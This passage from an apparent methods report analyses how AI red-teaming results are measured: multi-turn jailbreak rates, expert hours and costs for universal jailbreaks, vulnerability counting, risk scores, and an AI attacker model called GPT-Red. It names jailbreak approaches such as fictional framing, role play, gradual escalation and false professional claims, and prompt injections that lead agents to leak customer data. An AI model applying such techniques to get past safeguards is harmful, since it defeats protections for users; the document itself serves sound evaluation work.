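| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

All three Amazon Nova models moved in the opposite direction from the other models in the table. Nova 2 Lite is the clearest case, with the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

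This fall is surprising because an attacker who can send several messages can always start with the single message that works. Extra turns could hardly have lowered the success rate if both tests had used the same requests and prompts and counted whole conversations, so the tests must have differed in more than the number of turns. The single-turn results cover content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract the system's instructions. The 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro may likewise reflect different requests as well as more turns.

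The rates in the multi-turn test are also easy to misread because they are shares of attacks, not of conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. If Claude Opus 4.5 had 4.8 attacks in every conversation, its 11.2% could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations contained a success. The share would be 11% if all the attacks in those conversations succeeded, and 54% if no conversation contained more than one success. Conley and Chang's results don't include the share of conversations with a success or the turn at which the first one occurred, so readers can't tell whether a model failed early or only after long pressure.

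Counting attacks also makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because attacks in the same conversation are not independent. Models faced an average of about 466 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 2.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between attacks in the same conversation, it would be about 4.2 points. Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, so much of the order within that group could be due to chance.

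The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is more convincing because both faced the same test. Switching on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A report that names only the model would omit a setting that had a larger effect than most of the differences in the table.

Conley and Chang also break down the multi-turn results by conversational strategy. Across all models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. The rates for individual harm categories are much weaker evidence. Most combinations of model and category had only five attacks, so one success changes the rate by 20 points. Conley and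 Chang advise against treating these rates as precise.

They recommend manually reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule finds models whose single-turn score is misleading, but not the most vulnerable ones. It would flag Nova 2 Lite for its low multi-turn rate and pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

The study tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add, and it used prompts chosen partly because they tend to succeed. Help Net Security reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. The general pattern therefore appears in more than one set of models, though both studies come from Cisco.

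### What an expert's hours measure

Turns are a poor measure of effort when attackers work in different ways. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute's red team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts until the system complied. A person might spend a day planning 50 messages. Counting turns would make the first attack look far harder than the second.

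The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the Institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes with the first system and more than seven hours with the second, about 40 times as long.

These times don't measure the wait for a first harmful answer, which may come much sooner than an attack that works across many requests. They also depend on several things besides the system's defences:

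- Prior knowledge: the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes.
- Skill: the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.
- Tools: in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with such a tool may spend fewer hours on the same system than it did before.
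- Access: a tester who can see why a filter blocked a message learns faster than an outsider.

The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. One search on each of two systems is too little evidence for that figure. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, one search will take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time, even when the two systems are equally hard. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. The figure of 40 is very uncertain, although real searches may vary less than this model assumes, and the Institute's account of the two attacks supports the view that the second system was harder.

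The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, such a gap can occur within a single model, partly because some filters cover only one category. A developer could therefore quote either time for the same product.

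The Institute's list of publications in late November 2026 included no second trends report, but figures for newer models have appeared elsewhere. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the harmful cybersecurity requests it tested on GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before the updates, and it isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for biological misuse on another system.

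OpenAI reports that in every round of testing GPT-5.6, released in 2026, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the rules, and saw at once how the filters had classified each message. Real attackers have none of this access, so they might need much longer. The access also makes the test more informative for the developer, because testers find more weaknesses in the same time.

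A report should give the time people worked in person-hours, separately from the time that automated tools ran unattended. Three people who work together for two hours spend six person-hours. The four private organisations that also tested GPT-5.6 had access for more than a month, but we can infer little from that about how long anyone worked. If the experts give up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", which is censored in the same way as a conversation that reaches its turn limit.

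### Converting effort into money

Measuring cost in money puts labour and computing on the same scale. Suppose two attackers break the same system, an expert's time costs $100 an hour, and each message costs two cents.

| | Careful expert | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expert hours | 7 | 1 |
| Cost of messages | $1 | $100 |
| Cost of labour | $700 | $100 |
| Total cost | $701 | $200 |

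The automated search needed 100 times as many messages as the careful expert to break the system, but only a seventh as many expert hours. The automated search cost less in total, which is what matters to an attacker who can choose between them.

The total also changes with prices unrelated to safety. At 20 cents per message, the automated search would cost $1,100 and the careful expert $710, so the expert would become cheaper. Likewise, an expensive model can look more secure than a cheap one that fails after the same number of messages. A report should list the number of messages, the hours and the prices so that readers can recalculate the total. It should also state whether the total includes the cost of developing the attack tool, which may have taken months to build but can be reused in many later attacks.

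Costs can also be censored, as in FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 for two models. An average that treated this minimum as the actual cost would be too low. With enough searches, a tester could plot the cumulative success curve against dollars instead of turns.

A developer's total spending on tests, like a total number of turns, measures activity. OpenAI's automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is over a million dollars. The best attack from these searches solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark while OpenAI's safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts, who had inside access, often needed only hours to find jailbreaks. A successful attack could therefore cost less than OpenAI's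 searches did.

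## Counting vulnerabilities

Many reports give the number of vulnerabilities found, which readers can easily confuse with the number of successful attempts. In the invented example, the team recorded 48 successes in 600 attempts, but many of those successes exploited the same vulnerability in the chatbot. A developer planning repairs needs the number of distinct vulnerabilities.

### From 48 successes to five weaknesses

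The team can get from one number to the other in four steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. The team checks that the judge didn't mistake a harmless response for a success, then repeats the attack from the saved messages and settings and notes how often it works.
2. Group the successes by cause. The team removes one element of each attack at a time to find out which one it depends on, and puts successes that depend on the same element together.
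3. Rate the severity of each weakness by the worst thing an attacker can do with it.
4. Record the affected version of the system, including its filters and instructions.

Suppose all 48 successes are real and the team arrives at this list:

| Weakness | Successes | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Complies when a request is framed as fiction | 20 | Low |
| Loses track of its rules in long conversations | 15 | Medium |
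| Accepts any claim to be a professional | 11 | Medium |
| Overlooks some requests in a less common language | 1 | Low |
| Does not check requests inside attached files | 1 | Critical |

When testers build many attacks from the same components, they can also use statistics to look for the components that make attacks succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, subtracts the success rate of attacks without a component from the rate of attacks with it. This works best when a program combines the components at random, because an expert tends to use the good ones together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

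The version matters because a weakness can disappear or return between releases. In the FAR.AI tests, ten expert-built attacks worked reliably on biological requests against Grok 4.3, and none did against Grok 4.5. The newer model did no better in the other four domains. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check whether GPT-6 Astra resisted them. Such a check requires a usable record of the earlier jailbreaks.

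### How the grouping rule sets the total

The team could print several other totals from the same log, all under the heading "vulnerabilities found":

- 48 successful attempts
- 19 pairings of a goal with a method that reached it
- 14 goals reached
- 5 causes
- 3 attack methods that worked at least once

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace two failures to the same line of code and fix both with one patch. A language model has no such line, so the team could instead group successes that the same repair would stop, but the count would then depend on the repair. A filter that blocks one exact message might stop only one success, which would give a count of 48 weaknesses, while retraining that stops every success would give a count of one. The total of five is therefore a judgement, and a report should state the rule behind it. Having a second person group the successes independently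 would show how much the total depends on who did the grouping.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how strongly a count can depend on the rule for deciding what is new. The researchers grouped short pieces of language-model output by word overlap, the number of words two pieces share divided by the number of different words they use between them. When they required an overlap of one half, nearly every piece counted as new, and the total seemed unlimited. Lowering the requirement to one quarter gave estimated totals of about 191 for one task and 550 for another from the same data.

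### Why a safer system can have a longer list

Even with a fixed grouping rule, the count rises with the amount of testing. Suppose chatbots X and Y have ten weaknesses each, but Y's are five times harder to expose and its developer pays for ten times as many attempts. Testers may then find more weaknesses in Y than in X, even though Y is harder to break.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
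| Chance that one attempt exposes a given weakness | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Attempts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Weaknesses found, on average | 6.3 | 8.6 |

The safer chatbot has the longer list. With 200 attempts, the testers would have found only 1.8 weaknesses in Y on average. More skilled testers would also find more, because they have a higher chance of exposing each weakness. Reporting only whether testers found at least one vulnerability doesn't help either. According to Davies, the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it tested, so the answer would be yes for all of them.

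### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct weaknesses found against the amount of testing. If the curve is still rising when the exercise ends, more testing would probably find more weaknesses. A curve drawn from a single log has random jumps, but the team can smooth it by calculating how many distinct weaknesses a random selection of its successful attempts would contain on average.

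| Successes selected at random | Distinct weaknesses, on average |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 4.5 |
| 48 | 5.0 |

A quarter of the successes is almost enough to find the three common weaknesses. After that, the curve rises only because of the two weaknesses that appeared once each. Its slope at the end is 2/48, or about 0.04 weaknesses per additional success.

This slope is also the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will expose a new weakness. I. J. Good published it in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate comes from removing one of the 48 successes at random and checking whether its weakness still appears among the other 47. Only the two weaknesses seen once would no longer appear, so the removed success would have been a new discovery in 2 cases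 out of 48.

The 4% estimate is per successful attempt. Per attempt of any kind, the estimate is 2/600, or 0.33%, so the team should expect to need about 300 more attempts like these to find a sixth weakness. If a report gives the 4% without saying that it counts only successes, readers could think further testing is twelve times as productive as it is.

The estimate is rough with so few successes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to language models' training data, quotes a worst-case bound on the error for n independent draws from a fixed population. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n). That is about five percentage points for 10,000 draws but 75 for 48, which guarantees almost nothing. The usual error is much smaller than the bound.

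### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

The total number of weaknesses is harder to estimate than the chance of finding another. Anne Chao proposed a method in 1984, in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, that uses only the rarest finds. If many weaknesses have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the testers have probably missed many others. With S weaknesses found, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, the bias-corrected version of her estimate, known as Chao1, is:

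estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

For the invented exercise, this gives 5 + (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 6. The original version adds f₁² / (2f₂) instead, which the team can't calculate because no weakness appeared exactly twice.

One decision about grouping can change the estimate a great deal. If the team found that one of the 11 successes in the third group had a different cause, it would have six weaknesses, three of them seen once, and the estimated total would rise from 6 to 9. If it treated every success as a separate weakness, the estimated total would be 1,176 and the Good–Turing estimate would be 100%. Statisticians usually read Chao1 as a lower limit, because a system may have any number of weaknesses too rare to appear in the log.

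*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates, which ecologists use to count species, to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the tested program's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library for a week.

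| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Estimated total | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |
| Share found, by that estimate | 78% | 98% | 99.7% |

The totals for 12 and 24 hours are calculated from the published counts. After 24 hours and 125 million inputs, the 98% estimate implied that about 110 paths remained, but AFL found almost 300 more by the end of the week. Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

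AFL never crashed the library, but its path counts can still be used to estimate the risk of a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a crash would have counted as a new species, so the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. A red team with no successes could calculate the same estimate from kinds of response, if it grouped responses finely enough for a harmful answer to count as a new kind.

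### What happens when testers pursue what works

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that every success is an independent draw from the same population. Human testers' successes are rarely independent, because someone who discovers that the chatbot accepts fictional framing will use it again on other goals. If the team added 100 more successes with that framing, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 4.2% (2/48) to 1.4% (2/148), although nobody had looked any harder for a sixth weakness.

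Leaving out repeat reports pushes the estimate up. If a company pays only for the first report of each weakness, testers have no reason to submit repeats, so every weakness in the log appears only once. The estimate is then 100%, even if the testers have found every weakness.

Automated tools can have the same problem. The fuzzer AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolated figure for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way the fuzzer adapts its search.

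Counting each weakness once per tester, however often that person exploited it, is a partial remedy. Suppose six people worked separately on the invented exercise and all 11 successes in the third group came from one of them, while at least three people found each of the two most common weaknesses. The number of weaknesses counted only once then rises from two to three. With six testers, the version of Chao's formula for such data multiplies the added term, here 3, by 5/6, which gives an estimate of 5 + 5/6 × 3 = 7.5 weaknesses.

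No version of the formula covers attacks that nobody could have tried. Böhme limits all statistical claims to the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, the estimate of six applies only to weaknesses that methods A, B and C can expose, so a fourth method might find several more.

### FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 avoids unequal effort by running the same attacks against every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources. The components include 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, as well as additions, text transformations and follow-up messages. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million valid ones. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

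A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They tested it on all 72 only if it succeeded on four of those eight and then on half of another 24.

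| Model | Random search, of 1,000 | Expert-guided, of 500 | Total | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The counts are directly comparable because all four models faced the same 1,500 combinations, the same requests and the same judge. The settings differed slightly, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning level in the first stage. Timm and colleagues expect a lower level to make a model easier to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain the zeros.

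The table also shows how much skill matters. Random search alone found 14% of Grok's total and 7% of Gemini's. Per combination, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini.

Dividing 448 by 1,500 gives 30%, which is the share of combinations that passed the test, not the share of harmful requests that Grok answered. That share also depends on the mix of random and expert-guided combinations. With 500 random and 1,000 expert-guided combinations, the same two success rates would have given a total of about 800. The random search's 6.3% is more meaningful because it estimates how common universal jailbreaks are among combinations drawn in this way, while the expert's 77% reflects one person's choices.

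A model with a count of zero may still have given harmful answers. A combination that worked on 53 of the 72 requests in every domain would not appear in the table. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

The judge's errors probably made the counts too low. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. The strongest attacks may produce successes that are easier for the judge to recognise, so the undercount could be smaller.

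### Whether 448 jailbreaks are 448 weaknesses

Two combinations that differ in one addition can exploit the same fault. Timm and colleagues give the example of ten working jailbreaks that are all minor variations of one technique. They correct for this in their cost estimates by measuring the overlap between each pair of combinations. They calculate it like the word overlap above, but with components instead of words, and leave out components that appear in every combination.

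If all m jailbreaks are equally effective and every pair has the same overlap r, the effective number is m / (1 + (m − 1)r), the same formula as for correlated attempts at one goal. With an assumed overlap of 0.2, the 385 expert-guided jailbreaks for Grok would count as about 4.9 distinct ones, and the 63 from random search as about 4.7. Having six times as many jailbreaks would barely raise the effective number. The published totals of 448 and 249 are not corrected for overlap.

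Overlap in components is only a proxy for a shared cause. Two attacks with no common component may both succeed because nothing checks the model's output, and one new filter would stop both. Timm and colleagues argue that the expert and the random search exposed the same weak points, because their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs. The correlation shows that both tended to do better on the same pairs, but they could have exploited different faults.

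### What the cost figures compare

The $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search divided by the number of finds, which implies spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. That division is impossible with zero finds, so the $14,200 comes from a different formula. It models an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first universal jailbreak. For a model with no finds, the formula replaces the missing count with the rule of three's upper limit, which gives a 95% confidence lower limit on that attacker's cost.

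Using the same formula for all four models reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. In the four domains where the search succeeded, the cost is then $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The lower limit is still 69 to 139 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The limit is also the same for both models with no finds and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the test and can't rank the models that share it.

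The choice of formula changes which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives cyber as the cheapest domain to attack in Grok 4.5, at $24. Under the formula for the screening attacker, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

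### When one finding decides a release

One clear advantage of a count over a success rate is that a rare failure stays visible. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot repairs the three most common weaknesses. That removes 46 of the 48 successes and cuts the per-attempt rate from 8% to 0.3%, but the critical weakness remains. If the one success that exposed it produced usable instructions for a poison, and another tester can reproduce it, the developer has reason to delay the release however low the rate is.

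Something similar happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic understood that the reason was a possible way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department later lifted the controls, and by 2 July Anthropic had announced the return of Fable 5.

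The dispute was about severity and evidence. Anthropic described the issue as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In its statement on the suspension, it also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. A reproducible record would have let both sides test the same weakness, though it would not have settled how serious that weakness was.

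Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks that outsiders report, and that they assess those reports privately. Gleave has a stake too, because he runs FAR.AI, which publishes such findings.

Shared rating schemes could make these disputes easier to resolve. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published an early draft of one. SecurityBrief lists its four measures:

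- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many different tasks it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a practical attack
- how easily others could discover it

The sum of the four scores gives an initial rating, from informational to critical.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a similar scheme for cyberattacks that scores each measure from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the capability a jailbreak adds matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the result. A jailbreak that only helps someone overload a website with traffic may score zero for added capability, because attackers can already buy that service. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

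The zero point of this scale moves as publicly available tools improve. A jailbreak rated severe in 2026 could add nothing to an attacker's options in 2028, so a list of severe weaknesses needs to include the date of each rating and the version of the system.

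## Single risk scores and comparisons between reports

An executive approving a release or a buyer choosing between two products may want one number instead of a long list of rates and weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks exports scan results as a PDF for executives that includes an overall risk score, and garak can condense a scan into a score from 1.0 to 5.0. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, a single result lets people compare two systems, or the same system at two different times.

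A single risk score leaves out which attack worked, how much harm it could do and how many attempts the result is based on. Two very different systems can therefore get the same score. The score also depends on the test, so it can change even when the system hasn't.

### How garak calculates its score

In garak, a "probe" is a set of attack prompts of one kind, and a "detector" is a judge that checks the replies. Each pairing of probe and detector has a pass rate, which is one minus the attack success rate. It also has a z-score, which compares that pass rate with those of other models. The calculation has five steps:

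1. Grade the pass rate and the z-score of each pairing from 1 (awful) to 5 (great). garak's developers set the boundaries between grades from experience.
2. Keep the lower of the two grades.
3. Sort the pairings by tier, which reflects how important the probe is. Only tiers 1 and 2 count.
4. Calculate the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier, which is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals.
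5. Average the two tiers, giving tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2, and round to one decimal place.

Suppose a system has tier 1 grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and tier 2 grades of 4 and 4. The harmonic mean is 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5 for tier 1 and 4 for tier 2. The system's score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3.0. With ordinary averages, both tiers and the system would score 4. The harmonic mean is closer to the lowest grade, which suits the developers' aim of keeping failures visible and scoring uneven systems lower.

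Small changes to the example show what the score can hide. The tier 2 grades are 4 and 4 in every row.

| Tier 1 grades | Score |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3.0 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 3.8 |
| twenty 5s and one 1 | 4.1 |

The first two systems need different repairs, since one has a single severe failure and the other is mediocre almost everywhere. In the third row, the worst grade improves by one step and the score rises by 0.8. If the pass rate was just below a grade boundary, a few replies could cause that jump, and the score has no confidence interval to show this uncertainty. A detector that wrongly counts harmless replies as successful attacks could lower the score just as sharply, which is a real risk given how often Grok 4.1's verdicts differed from those of garak's built-in judges.

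The first and last rows include the same severe failure, but the last row has 20 excellent grades diluting it instead of three. The harmonic mean reduces this dilution but doesn't prevent it, so a scan with many easy probes can make a system look safer.

The score also depends on how probes are assigned to tiers. garak gives a probe a higher tier if it indicates a security risk, concerns a common configuration or tests resistance to attack. Tier 3 contains probes whose importance depends on the context, and the score ignores them even if a company will use the system in exactly that context. The tier definitions list a low pass rate as a concern only for tier 1, while for tier 2 they list a low z-score as a possible problem. Yet the formula lets a low pass rate reduce the grade in both tiers.

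Garak's developers call relying on the score instead of the full results "a security risk - without exceptions". They recommend the score only for people who absolutely have to produce a single number, and only for comparing runs that use the same version and configuration of garak. They expect that an unchanged system's score will probably get worse with each new version. Garak also prints a checksum, a short code that identifies comparable runs. Scores are comparable only if their checksums match, and even then the reader still has to check whether the tested system's own filters and settings stayed the same.

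### When the grade changes and the system does not

The z-score is the system's pass rate minus the average pass rate of a reference group, divided by the group's standard deviation. garak's *Calibration* calls this group a "bag" of models. The developers choose recent models of various sizes, with at most two from any provider.

Suppose a chatbot passes 80% of the attempts in one probe, while the models in the bag average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its z-score is +1. The developers then replace the bag with newer models, which average 88% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed and it still passes 80%, but its z-score is now −1, which moves it from the edge of "much better than average" to the edge of "much worse than average".

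A chatbot can also have a good z-score and a poor pass rate, or the reverse, at a single point in time. If it passes 30% on a probe where the bag averages 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its z-score is an excellent +1.5, although most attacks succeed. If it passes 97% where the bag averages 99% with a standard deviation of one point, its z-score is −2, although only 3% of attacks succeed. Keeping the lower grade stops the first result from looking good but also penalises the second. garak sets a minimum standard deviation, which limits how far tiny differences can move the z-score.

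Garak's developers prefer open-weight models for the bag because they are the easiest to test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that open-weight models were generally less robust in a prompt-injection contest with 464 participants. If the same is true of the models in garak's bag, a closed commercial model can get a good z-score with only ordinary resistance. If a report gives the pass rate, the z-score and the date of the bag, readers can separate the system's performance from that of the models it is compared with.

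### A risk score that counts the attacker's effort

Palo Alto Networks calculates its risk score differently. Its attacking agent starts with simple techniques and moves on to more sophisticated ones. The score depends on how many goals the agent achieved, how many techniques it needed and how complex those techniques were.

This addresses a gap in the success rate, which doesn't show how hard the goals were to reach. Suppose the agent achieves 10 of 40 goals on each of two systems. On system A it succeeds with the first simple technique, and on system B only after a long series of complex ones. The success rate is 25% for both, but system A is easier to attack. garak's score would reflect that difference only if the difference affected the pass rates.

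Palo Alto Networks describes what goes into the score but gives no formula, so an outsider can't tell how many extra techniques offset one more achieved goal. The number of techniques also depends on the order in which the agent tries them. If the company had the agent try an effective technique first, every vulnerable system would suddenly seem easier to attack.

Users can also correct the judge's verdicts and have the software recalculate the risk score. Two reports on the same scan may therefore have different scores if only one team checked the results. If that team reviewed only the attacks the judge marked as successful, its corrections could only reduce the number of successes. For each correction, the exported file records the original verdict, the new verdict, the user and the time.

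### What has to match in two reports

Comparing a published attack success rate with another requires the same care as comparing two scores. The threat-model account of Chouldechova and colleagues gives the underlying reason, and in practice a reader can check six things:

- **Goals:** both reports use the same requests in the same proportions, since a change of mix can raise the overall rate while every category improves.
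- **Attackers:** the same people or tools made the attempts, with the same knowledge of the system.
- **Budget:** the attackers had the same number of attempts, turns and hours per goal, and stopped under the same rule.
- **Judge:** the same judge applied the same instructions and threshold.
- **System settings and safeguards:** reasoning level, instructions, tools and filters were the same, except for any the comparison is meant to test.
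- **Version and date:** the report identifies the exact release of the system and of the testing software.

If a report leaves out one of these, readers can't assume it matched. The judge is easy to overlook because it may change without notice. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, examined commercial services that rate how toxic a text is, such as the Perspective API. Providers frequently retrain these services, so a researcher who compares an older model's published score with a fresh score for a new model may be using two different judges.

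Version labels can prevent some of these mistakes. UK Government BEIS's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to the Inspect Evals collection of tests, gives each test a number and a letter. The number changes when the scoring, data, prompts or time limits change, and the letter changes when only the commands for running the test change. Results from versions 3-A and 3-B are comparable, while those from 3-B and 4-A may not be. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation of a catalogue of safety filters, describes software that enforces such a rule. Two scores are comparable only if they belong to the same group, which requires the same dataset revision, among other things.

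Testers of agents also need to restore the starting state between runs, because one attack can change the environment for the next. For example, an earlier attack may have led the agent to email out a customer's data or store a false instruction in its memory. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios in 10 real applications, with procedures for restoring the starting state. Each scenario also sets the attacker's goal, access and limits.

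The GreyZone benchmark tests the red-teaming tools instead of the agents. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a tool finds nothing, either the system resisted the attacks or the tool never reached the weakness. Their benchmark checks the outcome independently of the tool's own report. In an online shop, for example, it searches outgoing email for real customer data. They have connected four tools, including Promptfoo, Dreadnode and PyRIT, but their preliminary evaluation covers only Promptfoo on two applications, so it can't yet rank the tools.

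### GPT-Red and human testers on the same scenarios

Changing the attacker can change the result even when the target stays the same. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models tried to break into a vulnerable test computer. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, so it would be the more useful attacker for finding many ways in.

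OpenAI reported a much larger gap in July 2026. It had trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections, by playing against defenders that were learning at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and the scenarios came from the contest with 464 participants, which OpenAI recreated internally. A reader who saw the two rates in separate reports, without a description of the attackers, could easily conclude that GPT-5.1 had become far more vulnerable.

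The comparison did not hold effort equal between the two sides. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in the technical paper *GPT-Red* that GPT-Red could repeatedly try an attack on the target and revise it before submitting a final version. People in the contest could also see the target's replies before submitting, but the paper does not match their number of tries or time with GPT-Red's.

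Results from a third attacker, GPT-5.5, help explain why GPT-Red did better than the human testers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the testers when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and considerably better when it had access. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people may therefore come from being able to use the target to search for attacks that work. GPT-Red's training also helped, since it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 with the same number of calls to the target. Wallace and colleagues don't report a comparison between GPT-Red and people with an equal number of calls.

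The 13% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, but it can't be the share that people broke at least once. The contest's organisers collected 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios. That is at least 35% of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds. The true share is higher because GPT-5.1 took part only in the second round and so faced fewer than 37 scenarios.

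The 13% also doesn't match the contest's headline rates, which count every try and range from 0.5% to 8.5%. The technical paper calls the 13% an average attack success rate. It may be closer to a rate per submitted attack, since people submitted 67,634 attacks for judging across all 13 models and 8,648 of them (12.8%) succeeded. The 12.8% isn't specific to GPT-5.1, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

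An average over contest participants also understates what skilled testers can do. Counting attempts can be unfair to an automated attacker, which, as Nasr and colleagues note, may make far more attempts in less time. A fair comparison would give skilled testers and GPT-Red the same scenarios and report the share in which each succeeds at several budgets of calls, hours and money.

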